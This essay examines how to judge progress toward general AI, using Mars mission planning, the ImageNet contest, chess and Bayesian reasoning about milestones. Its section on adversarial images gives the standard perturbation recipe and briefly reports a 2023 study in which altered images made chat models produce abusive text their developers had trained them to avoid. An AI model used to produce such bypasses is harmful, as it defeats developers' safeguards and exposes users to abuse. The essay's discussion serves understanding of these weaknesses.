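NASA's current crewed programme, Artemis, is aimed first at the Moon. Artemis II took astronauts around it in April 2026. Artemis III, due in mid-2027, will practise meeting and docking with commercial landers, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA hopes to land people on the Moon in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin after seeing test results. These flights will give crews and engineers experience needed for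 a Mars mission. But NASA's paper on mass warns against extrapolating from lunar transport costs, because Mars is much farther away and its gravity is stronger.

SpaceX designed Starship, a very large rocket, to fly to the Moon and Mars. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026. On its next flight, in November, the upper stage spent most of a day in space and returned to the launch site, where the tower caught it in mechanical arms (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). The booster, which SpaceX had also hoped to catch, came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. Wall points out in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) that SpaceX has yet to show it can reuse either stage quickly.

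Quick reuse matters because Starship has to refuel in orbit. The rocket equation limits how much velocity a ship can gain from one load of propellant, but refilling its tanks in orbit lets it gain more. With the exhaust speed used in the table, a ship and cargo weighing 200 tonnes would need about 420 tonnes of propellant for the departure burn alone. If each tanker delivered 100 tonnes, that would take five extra launches. The real number is unknown even for a lunar Starship, which would require refuelling flights in two different orbits, according to Dinner (2026) in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*.

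Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen from one ship to another. SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks within a single Starship. It had not attempted a ship-to-ship transfer by Starship's 13th test flight in July, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). SpaceX used the two flights since then to reach orbit, release satellites and practise recovery.

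NASA is also working on nuclear electric propulsion, in which a reactor generates electricity to drive gas out of the thrusters. In November it completed a major review of Space Reactor-1 Freedom, an uncrewed spacecraft that will demonstrate the technology (NASA, 2026). The thrust is very low, but the spacecraft needs much less propellant because a higher exhaust speed makes the exponent in the rocket equation smaller. NASA plans to launch it by the end of 2028 and reach Mars in 2029, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028* (2026). Faster trips with later versions could reduce a crew's exposure to radiation.

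All this progress has not brought the forecast dates much closer. In December 2026 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he hoped to land Starship on Mars without a crew in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). He had announced in February that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first. In 2020 he had been confident of landing people on Mars by the end of 2026, according to 胡's *马斯克：SpaceX有望2028年实现无人登月* (2026). In six years SpaceX had gone from prototypes to an orbital rocket that it could catch, yet Musk still hoped for even the easier, uncrewed landing only in another five or six years. Engineers can use a good list of requirements to see what is left to do, but not to predict when governments and companies will pay for it or whether priorities will change.

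### Can anyone judge AI in the same way?

Bill Benzon compared the two goals in *AGI and Superintelligence vs. Humans on Mars* (2020), a post on his blog, New Savanna. People have walked on the Moon, lived in orbit for as long as a year and landed robots on Mars. Engineers can compare these achievements with what a crewed Mars mission requires. Benzon argued that AI researchers have no framework for such comparisons. His example was machine translation, which was already impressive, but nobody would have relied on it for legal documents. He saw no evaluation from which developers could learn, in any detail, how to make these systems good enough for lawyers.

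Benzon traces the difference to basic knowledge. Engineers understand the mechanics and chemistry of a Mars flight and know a good deal about keeping people alive on one, but researchers don't know how people perceive and reason, or how to design a machine that does so equally well. He therefore thinks arguments about AGI resemble science fiction more than a feasibility study.

Benzon treats the lack of a theory of intelligence and the lack of a list of requirements for AGI as the same gap. A theory would explain how a mind works, while a list would only state what an AGI has to do. Lawyers, for example, could specify what they need from a translation without knowing how translators think. So a useful list might be possible without a theory, although it would be harder to know whether it was complete.

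Inventors do not always wait for a theory. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and chose shapes by measurement, years before physicists had a theory of lift good enough for designing wings. Developers of language models have likewise worked largely by trial and error. OpenAI met its target for an AI research assistant without first explaining how human researchers think. These cases weaken the argument that AGI must be far off because nobody understands intelligence. They do not answer Benzon's complaint about measurement, because people who build by trial and error may also be unable to say how much work remains.

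Early aviation shows that measurements can mislead badly when people don't know which part is missing. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Brooks discusses a comparison people often put to him, with Lord Kelvin and others who declared heavier-than-air flight impossible in the 1890s, less than a decade before the Wrights flew. Brooks suggests that so many failures had discouraged them because the machines seemed to have enough lift and engine power. The machines lacked control, and the Wrights succeeded because they worked out how to steer.

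The Wrights' rival Samuel Langley was ahead on the measures that looked important. In 1896 his unpiloted, steam-powered model flew more than half a mile. The engine of his full-sized aircraft produced about 52 horsepower, against 12 for the Wrights' engine. But the aircraft was structurally weak, and its pilot had little means of controlling it. On 8 December 1903 it fell into the Potomac River for the second time in two months. The Wrights flew nine days later.

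Optimists argue that if one missing idea separated failed aircraft from working ones, AGI may also be one idea away, and deep learning, the method behind today's AI, may already have supplied it. Brooks rejects the comparison because he thinks AI lacks at least a hundred things as important as control was for flight. His example is a robot that looks after an elderly man at home. It would have to lift a frail body safely and work out what the man means by "the red thing over there" as he begins to lose his words. Even recognising red in changing light is a skill, though people use it without noticing.

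Brooks does not list the hundred missing things, so his number is an impression of how large the problem is. Even if the number is right, a hundred missing abilities might not need a hundred discoveries. Training larger systems on more data could supply many of them at once, and the remaining distance would then be much shorter than his number implies. If each ability needs its own breakthrough, Brooks's pessimism is justified. The history of flight can't show which is true of AI.

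Brooks also points out that aeroplanes still can't do everything birds do. Aeroplanes fly faster and farther, but a person can't use one to take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree. Hardly anyone thinks the Wrights therefore failed, because people mostly wanted flight for transport. People have not reached similar agreement about which human abilities an AGI could do without.

### Overpopulation on Mars

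Mars also appears in an argument about when to start preparing for AI's dangers. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too remote to work on usefully. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

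Overpopulation could only develop long after the first landing, and the settlers would see it coming as their numbers grew, but the first crew would need air immediately. Ng's comparison fits if the dangers of advanced AI would build up slowly after it arrived, with time to respond, while Russell's fits if developers need safeguards in place when they first switch on a sufficiently capable system.

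Russell also argues that the right time to start depends on both how far away the problem is and how long the preparation takes. If a danger is 20 years away and preparing for it takes 15, people can wait five years. If the danger is actually ten years away, they are already five years late. Someone unsure of the date therefore has reason to start before the danger looks close, especially if starting early takes few resources. A Mars crew's life-support system may have to run for 1,100 days, so a full-length test takes three years, whatever the launch date.

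## What did photo recognition show about progress toward AGI?

Photo recognition is one of the few AI milestones that people can now study from start to finish. Researchers at MIT planned a first version in 1966. Progress was slow until 2012, and about three years later a program matched a trained person on the standard test.

### A summer's work, or five years

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) asked MIT's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. Their programs were to divide a camera's picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects. In July the system was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it was to move on to objects such as cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups.

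Papert chose the task partly because people could work on its parts separately. He divided it into jobs such as measuring colour, finding regions of constant surface, tracing outlines and classifying curves, and assigned eleven people to them.

A 2014 cartoon from the webcomic xkcd suggests how hard the task had come to seem. In it, a programmer needs a few hours to make an app check whether a user took a photo in a national park, but a research team and five years to make it check whether the photo shows a bird. According to a note to the cartoon, in the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky assigned "a couple of undergrads" the problem of identifying objects and expected a solution by the end of the summer. Papert's plan in the memo was less naive, since it covered only part of a system, for simple scenes, but it was still far too optimistic.

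The cartoon was too pessimistic. The photo-sharing site Flickr could respond with a working bird detector because its engineers had already spent about a year on software that recognised more than 1,000 things. Ten years later, *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* (Willison, 2024) called the bird task "trivially easy". Experts had underestimated the problem in 1966, but a joke about its difficulty still made sense to programmers in 2014, two years after the breakthrough.

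### The ImageNet contest

That breakthrough came in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that researchers gathered from the web and paid online workers to check. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photos, each with one of 1,000 labels, and then ran them on new photos whose labels the organisers kept secret. The labels included "abacus", "volcano" and more than 120 kinds of dog, whereas the main earlier contest had covered 20 kinds of object in total.

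Each photo had a single official label, even if it showed several objects, so programs could make five guesses. The main score was the *top-5 error*, the percentage of photos for which none of the five guesses matched the label. Researchers also report *top-1 accuracy*, which counts only the first guess.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
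| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |

Without AlexNet, the 2012 contest would have shown no progress, because the runner-up's error of 26.2% was slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner. The fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's is AlexNet's 16.4%, since the Toronto team reached the often-quoted 15.3% by training on extra ImageNet photos. The gain is still far larger than the year before. Most entrants switched to the same kind of program as AlexNet in 2013, and almost all had done so by 2014. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by a Microsoft team, reported an error of 4.94% and claimed in its subtitle to surpass human-level performance.

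### How a convolutional network labels a photo

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, a program that looks for small patterns everywhere in an image and combines them into larger ones. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the details. The image enters as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The first layer slides 96 filters across this grid, each covering 11 × 11 pixels. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it (*x*) by its own weights (*w*), adds a constant (*b*), and replaces any negative result with zero:

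output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right detects vertical edges, because its output is large where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one. Using the same filter at every position lets the network find an edge anywhere in the picture and keeps the number of weights small. The first layer has 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 of the network's roughly 60 million weights.

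Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can detect combinations of edges, then textures, then parts of objects. Between some layers the network keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, which makes its answer less sensitive to the exact position of a pattern. After five layers of filters, three more layers combine the results into a score *z* for each of the 1,000 labels. The network turns these scores into probabilities:

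*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*₁₀₀₀))

With only three labels, scores of 5 for "wolf", 3 for "husky" and 1 for "sled" would give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

Training sets the weights automatically. They start as small random numbers, so the network begins by guessing. For each training photo, a procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct label more probable. AlexNet's training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and can do many simple calculations at once.

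### Where the human figure came from

The "human level" that Microsoft's program passed was the error rate of one person. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the contest paper, built a web page that showed a photo beside the list of 1,000 labels, with 13 example pictures for each label. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, one annotator practised on 500 photos and then labelled 1,500 from the test set with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet did worse on the same photos, with an error of 6.8%. A second annotator practised on only 100 photos and then labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%, more than twice GoogLeNet's 5.8%.

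The first annotator labeled 1,500 photos, so their true error rate could plausibly be between about 4.0% and 6.2%. The difference between 4.94% and 5.1% is much too small to show which was better.

The annotator and the network also made different kinds of mistakes. Confusing similar breeds or species accounted for 37% of the annotator's errors but 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of the annotator's errors came from forgetting that the right label was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, photos with colour filters, and drawings or toys. In the sample, the annotator never missed an object because it was small or thin. Someone who cannot name 120 kinds of dog may still see well, so the contest made people look worse at recognising objects than they are.

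A separate part of the contest required programs to draw a box around the object they named, which the main score did not require. GoogLeNet's error rate there was 26.4%, about four times its rate for naming alone. Some of the difference comes from the difficulty of drawing an accurate box, but a program can also name a mosque from its surroundings without locating it in the picture.

### New photographs of the same things

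Researchers had tuned their programs on the same photos for years, so the scores might have reflected those particular photos more than any general skill. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building ImageNetV2, a new set of 10,000 photos. They took the photos from Flickr, chose ones from about the same period as the originals, and hired online workers to check the labels in the same way. Every program did worse on the new photos. Most lost 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

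Yet the ranking of the programs hardly changed. Their accuracy on the new photos followed the old accuracy closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on the old photos to 44.0% on the new ones, and a later program's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Later programs improved on AlexNet by slightly more on the new photos than on the old ones. They should have gained little on the new photos if developers had merely fitted them to the old test, so the improvement since 2012 was real.

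Much of the drop came from a flaw in how the researchers matched the two sets. They had measured how easy each photo was by the share of workers who agreed with its label, and chose new photos with the same distribution of shares. But only about ten workers checked each photo, so the shares were noisy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare this to matching coins by flipping each one ten times. Some fair coins will land heads every time and be matched with coins rigged to always land heads. In the same way, some hard photos looked easy by chance and entered the new set. After measuring again with 40 workers per photo and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop.

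Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built a harsher test in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 photos showed things such as a chair lying on its side or a teapot seen from above. Programs scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, counting only the 113 kinds of object that appear in both.

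In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that many of the photos were cluttered, so the test partly measured how well a program picks out the right object. He drew a box around each target object and ran the programs on the boxes alone. This recovered about 10 to 15 points of the published loss, and he estimated that even a more generous correction would leave a gap of at least 15 points. People scored about 95% in a pilot study, although their task was to list the objects they saw. Unusual angles seem to be a large part of the problem. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes work in which networks did worst when an object was turned 90 degrees from its usual position, whichever way it was turned.

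ImageNetV2 gives a reason to trust the contest as a record of progress on ordinary web photos, but ObjectNet shows that web photos had made the task easier. Uploaded photos of chairs usually show the chair upright, in a room, from standing height, and the networks had come to depend on those conditions.

### Adversarial images and texture

Some failures were much stranger than missing an overturned chair. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered very slightly in order to make a network misclassify it. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a simple recipe:

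altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

An attacker can use the gradient to find whether raising each pixel value would increase or reduce the network's error. The attacker then moves every value by the same tiny amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. Each change is too small to see, but about 150,000 of them all push the scores the same way. In a well-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photo "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the change, it labelled the photo "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

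Networks also relied on texture more than people do. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, was 22%. The contest results had already given a weak sign of this. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best entry for each kind of object from 2012 to 2014 and adjusted for how large the objects appeared. Accuracy was 94.6% on objects with a little texture and 90.5% on those with none.

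A high score on ordinary photos could not reveal this dependence, because real cats have both the shape and the fur of a cat.

### The same weaknesses in 2026

Newer models have reduced several of these weaknesses, although it has become harder to measure by how much. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet photos that researchers normally use for testing and ran ten models on them. Some were specialised image classifiers, and others were general models that handle both pictures and text, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

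EfficientNetV2, a classifier from 2021, was 9.8 points less accurate on toys, drawings and other imitations of real objects than it was overall. The drop was 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.6 for Google's Gemma 4. The researchers suggest that learning from language helped the general models, though these have probably also seen many more kinds of pictures.

Most models still depend on an object's surroundings to recognise it. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in the study, fell from 91.4% on whole photos to 58.0% when the researchers cropped each object tightly. Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. It was 16 points behind EVA-02 on whole photos but slightly ahead on cropped objects, so the usual whole-photo test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for recognising objects out of context.

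Volkov and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, a Google model trained on pictures and captions, on ObjectNet. The two models gave the same answer for 11,916 of 18,574 photos, and about 91% of those answers matched the official label, so each model got at least 58% of all the photos right. In 2018 the best networks got roughly 40% right.

Adversarial examples have been more difficult to eliminate. Developers can train networks on altered images, which makes attacks harder but does not stop them. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that altered images could make chat models produce abusive text their developers had trained them to avoid.

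Wrong labels now limit what further tests can show. The contest's organisers had found only five wrong labels in 1,500 test photos, or 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the photos they checked had wrong labels, including 3.8% that showed none of the 1,000 kinds of object. They applied a stricter standard and researched individual photos, tracing one labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identifying the snake as a sidewinder.

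Models trained on such labels learn to repeat the mistakes in them. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the official label on at least a third of the mislabelled photos. A very high ImageNet score therefore partly reflects skill at predicting how the original workers would have labelled a picture.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem in tests that researchers build from photos that models get wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photos are mislabelled, and a model correctly identifies 95% of the other 950. It will miss about 48 of those and be marked wrong on most of the 50, so about half of its apparent failures will be errors in the test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled, though this estimate relies largely on one annotator's judgement. A model that scores 60% on ImageNet-Hard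 may have little room to improve, because most of its failures could be labelling errors.

### A milestone of skill and a milestone of method

People can read the ImageNet results as a milestone in skill, completing one part of AGI, or in method, showing that large neural networks work when trained on large amounts of data with fast processors. The evidence for the two readings is quite different.

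Naming what is in a picture is clearly a mental skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it a small place in their list. But the contest tested a narrow form of it, with a fixed list of labels and one right answer. The score is also a poor measure of how general a model is. On the original labels, GPT-5.4 got 72.5% of first guesses right. In tests by Recht and colleagues, a network with a 2014 design got 74.2% on nearly the same photos. Yet GPT-5.4 can also read the text in a picture, answer questions about it and write software, and the older network can do none of these. GPT-5.4 probably scores lower because it was trained less on ImageNet's peculiar labels, which is further evidence that the contest tested a specialised skill.

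Later developers did not simply add other abilities to the classifiers that had won the contests, just as later engineers did not build spacecraft by simply adding parts to Sputnik. SigLIP2, for example, learned from captions instead of a fixed list of 1,000 labels.

There is a stronger case that photo recognition was a milestone in method. In a prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto researchers recall that most experts thought people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. Papert's plan was an early example of that approach. AlexNet had no separate program for regions, outlines or curves, because training produced whatever intermediate steps the network used. Anyone who measured progress after 1966 by counting the finished parts of Papert's system would have counted parts that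 AlexNet didn't need.

The prologue also describes an earlier failure that misled people for about twenty years. Researchers had backpropagation in the 1980s but struggled to train networks with many layers. Many concluded that the method did not work, when it mainly needed far more labelled data and computing power. A missed milestone can therefore be as hard to interpret as one that is reached, because the same method may fail at one scale and succeed at another.

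On its own, the 2012 result was weak evidence about anything except images. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about pictures, such as that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Language was a much better test of whether the method was general, because text has little in common with photographs.

The method passed that test, but only after researchers changed two important parts of it. Modern language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, which lets the network relate any word in a passage to any other. They also learn mainly by predicting the next word, so nobody has to label the text. Researchers kept the many layers of adjustable weights, backpropagation and graphics processors, and they continued to increase the scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, nearly 3,000 times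 as many as AlexNet.

In 2012 the Toronto team predicted that their results would improve simply with faster processors and bigger datasets. That is more specific than "large networks and lots of data", which a sceptic could call so vague that almost any later success would fit it. The prediction held for photographs over the next three years and for language over the following decade. The transformer then spread from language to photographs. EVA-02 uses one to classify photos, with fewer built-in assumptions about images than AlexNet had. The same ingredients would be unlikely to do so well in both fields if they suited only one kind of task.

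Progress in language therefore strongly supports the claim that the method is general, but not the claim that it is sufficient for AGI. Each field needed its own inventions, and nobody in 2012 could have worked out from AlexNet what language would require. The internet also already held enormous quantities of photographs and text that people had made for their own purposes. There is no comparable store of data on the forces a robot should apply when it folds a shirt, so success with photographs and text is weaker evidence about tasks of that kind.

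## When is success at one task evidence of progress toward general intelligence?

Success at photo recognition turned out to be good evidence about a method, but people could only be sure of this once the method had also worked on text. Anyone judging a milestone on the day it happens lacks that hindsight. According to one old objection, a new milestone is almost always worthless as evidence, because success at a single task shows nothing about general intelligence.

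### The first-step fallacy

In 1959 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", published a proposal for a program that would use logic to reason about everyday life. His example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. Given facts such as "the desk is at home" and "the car is at home", and some rules about walking and driving, the program would deduce that he should walk to his car and drive.

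The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in comments reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), questioned even small assumptions, such as the rule that "at" is transitive (if the man is at his desk and the desk is at home, the man is at home). He thought the gap between McCarthy's programme and its execution was enormous even in such a simple case, and he was not persuaded that anyone had taken the first step toward closing it.

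The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this remark into a general charge against AI research, which he called the *first-step fallacy*, crediting the name to Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI research is inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as ...". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon. In 2012 Hubert Dreyfus added that the phrase "first step" assumes a successful last step, and that a walker who makes good progress up a hill has no reason to expect to reach the sky.

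The monkey makes measurable progress up the tree, but it wrongly assumes that more climbing will get it past the treetop. Dreyfus thought that AI would reach a similar limit at the problem of relevance. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argues that people see at once what matters in a situation and ignore the rest, while programmers had to simplify a computer's surroundings before it could cope. A program can improve for years in a simplified world without having to work out what is relevant.

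Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the same fallacy in how people described newer systems. Admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and the language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell explains that such claims sound convincing because people notice the effort they put into chess or algebra, but not the far more complicated work their brains do when they look around a room or walk along a crowded pavement. They therefore tend to be most impressed when a machine does something that is hard for people, even though it may be fairly easy for machines.

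### Chess

Mitchell used chess as her example when she described the fallacy at a workshop, according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). Chess is a good test case because the milestone was clear, people had argued about it for decades, and we can now see what followed.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov.

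Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by looking ahead. Such a program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each sequence, using rules about factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each player, means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. Looking eight moves ahead means examining more than two trillion. Programmers reduce the work by skipping sequences that a sensible opponent would never allow, which in the best case cuts the two trillion positions to about three million. Deep Blue could examine some 200 million positions a second, using chips that IBM had designed for chess.

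This method is no help in getting a man to the airport, because it requires a complete list of legal moves and a rule for scoring the results, and everyday life provides neither. Before 1997, many people expected champion-level chess to require broad intelligence, because the people who played it well had that intelligence. The inference was reasonable for people, but it failed for a machine that reached the same level in a completely different way.

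Later game programs were more general. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from the rules and playing against itself. This was better evidence of a widely useful method than Deep Blue's victory. But all three games have fixed rules and clear outcomes, so AlphaZero's success was weak evidence that the method would work on tasks without them.

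### Papert's reply, and the record since 2020

Seymour Papert, who had planned MIT's summer vision project, wrote a long and angry reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert enjoys pointing out that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, but his more serious objections are about measurement.

Dreyfus had claimed that AI research kept repeating a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018). Papert asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress, and how much of it would prove him wrong. He thought "can computers play chess, yes or no?" was a bad question because some computers could play to some degree. He thought a useful claim about limits would have to specify how well a machine of a given size could play. Papert also accused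 Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. He wrote that even if the computers of the 1960s were too small for a task, one could still ask whether a computer with a million times the capacity could do it.

He also had an explanation for the apparent stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes. By 1968 the people working on supersonic airliners were specialists, none of whom could have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who counted only finished machines would see less and less progress as the field matured.

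Papert's point about capacity has held up best. Neural networks looked like a dead end until researchers had far more data and computing power, as the history of photo recognition shows. But he was mostly answering the charge that AI had stopped improving. Steady improvement at chess would not have shown that work on chess led to progress on other tasks, since the monkey in the analogy also climbs steadily. Anthony Oettinger's preface to Dreyfus's book is fairer to both sides. Oettinger wrote that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while others saw it as a normal part of solving very hard problems. The evidence in 1972 was consistent with either view.

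The general-purpose models developed since then are a much stronger reply. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of a text, yet in 2020 it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when a user gave it a few examples. Later models, with further training, write software and prove theorems. Today's chat models can plan McCarthy's trip to the airport and change the plan if the car has a flat tyre. This one line of development improved performance on many tasks, including some that earlier researchers had worked on separately with little success.

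Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, leads a group that has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, so one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared.

Bar-Hillel was therefore right about McCarthy's program, which was not the first step toward the machines that eventually had everyday knowledge. But anyone who used the same argument to dismiss GPT-3 in 2020 missed the start of a long run of progress, though that progress may still stop short of AGI. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* described a test in which AI systems repeatedly play a long strategy board game. They start reasonably well but, unlike a person, hardly improve with practice.

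### How far should a milestone move an estimate?

Dreyfus and Papert argued about whether there was progress. With probability theory, we can ask the more useful question of how much a particular success should change someone's mind.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. An AI system then passes a professional exam. The forecaster had thought that some system would pass by now with probability 0.9 if AGI was near, and 0.6 if it was not, because a system could get a long way by learning from past papers. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

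P(near, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 27%

Now suppose the milestone is a job trial, in which one system must learn twenty unfamiliar jobs from scratch. The forecaster again puts the chance of a pass at 0.9 if AGI is near, but at 0.1 if it is not. A pass raises the estimate from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

If AGI is close, a system is equally likely to pass the exam and the job trial, with a probability of 0.9 for each. The exam is weaker evidence that AGI is close because a system could also easily pass it if AGI were far away, with a probability of 0.6. The *likelihood ratio* of the exam result is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. For the job trial, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

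| Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 20% |
| AI passes the exam | 1.5 | 27% |
| AI fails the exam | 0.25 | 6% |
| AI passes the job trial | 9 | 69% |
| AI fails the job trial | 0.11 | 3% |

Failing the exam would have lowered the estimate to 6%, a bigger change than the rise from passing it. So an easy milestone can be worth watching even though reaching it is only weak evidence of progress. If AI systems keep failing at something they should be able to do long before AGI, that is a good reason to expect AGI to take a long time.

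The monkey's climb has a likelihood ratio of 1 because monkeys climb trees whether or not a Moon landing is near, so the climb should not change anyone's estimate. People can also disagree because they started from different estimates. A sceptic who began at 0.1% and accepted every number about the job trial would still end up just below 1%.

A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several milestones only if the results are independent once the forecaster has allowed for whether AGI is near. Five such exams, each with a ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and passing them all would raise the estimated probability that AGI is near from 20% to 65%. If a single skill gets a system through all five, the first pass raises the estimate to 27% and the other four add almost nothing.

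Forecasters have to choose the 0.6 and the 0.1 by judgement, but the arithmetic shows that these are the estimates they should write down before they see the result.

### What makes the ratio large

Success at a task is strong evidence of progress when a system nowhere near AGI would probably have failed. Success across a range of tasks is better evidence, provided that the same system has to do them all. Deep Blue would have failed any trial that added a second task. Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who contrasted Go with charades, a game that requires acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking. A system that was good at both would be much stronger evidence than a champion at either one. The tasks also have to extend beyond text. Epoch AI regards classic written tests of science, mathematics and coding as saturated, but judges that visual and spatial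 reasoning still lags.

Novelty matters because developers cannot prepare a system for a task they do not know about. Epoch AI tests models on puzzles from a game that it has never named. Models have improved at these puzzles, although their developers probably did not train them on that game. Models also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that models can use what they have learned somewhat beyond the tasks they practised. But outsiders can't be sure which tasks are new to a model, because companies do not publish all their training data.

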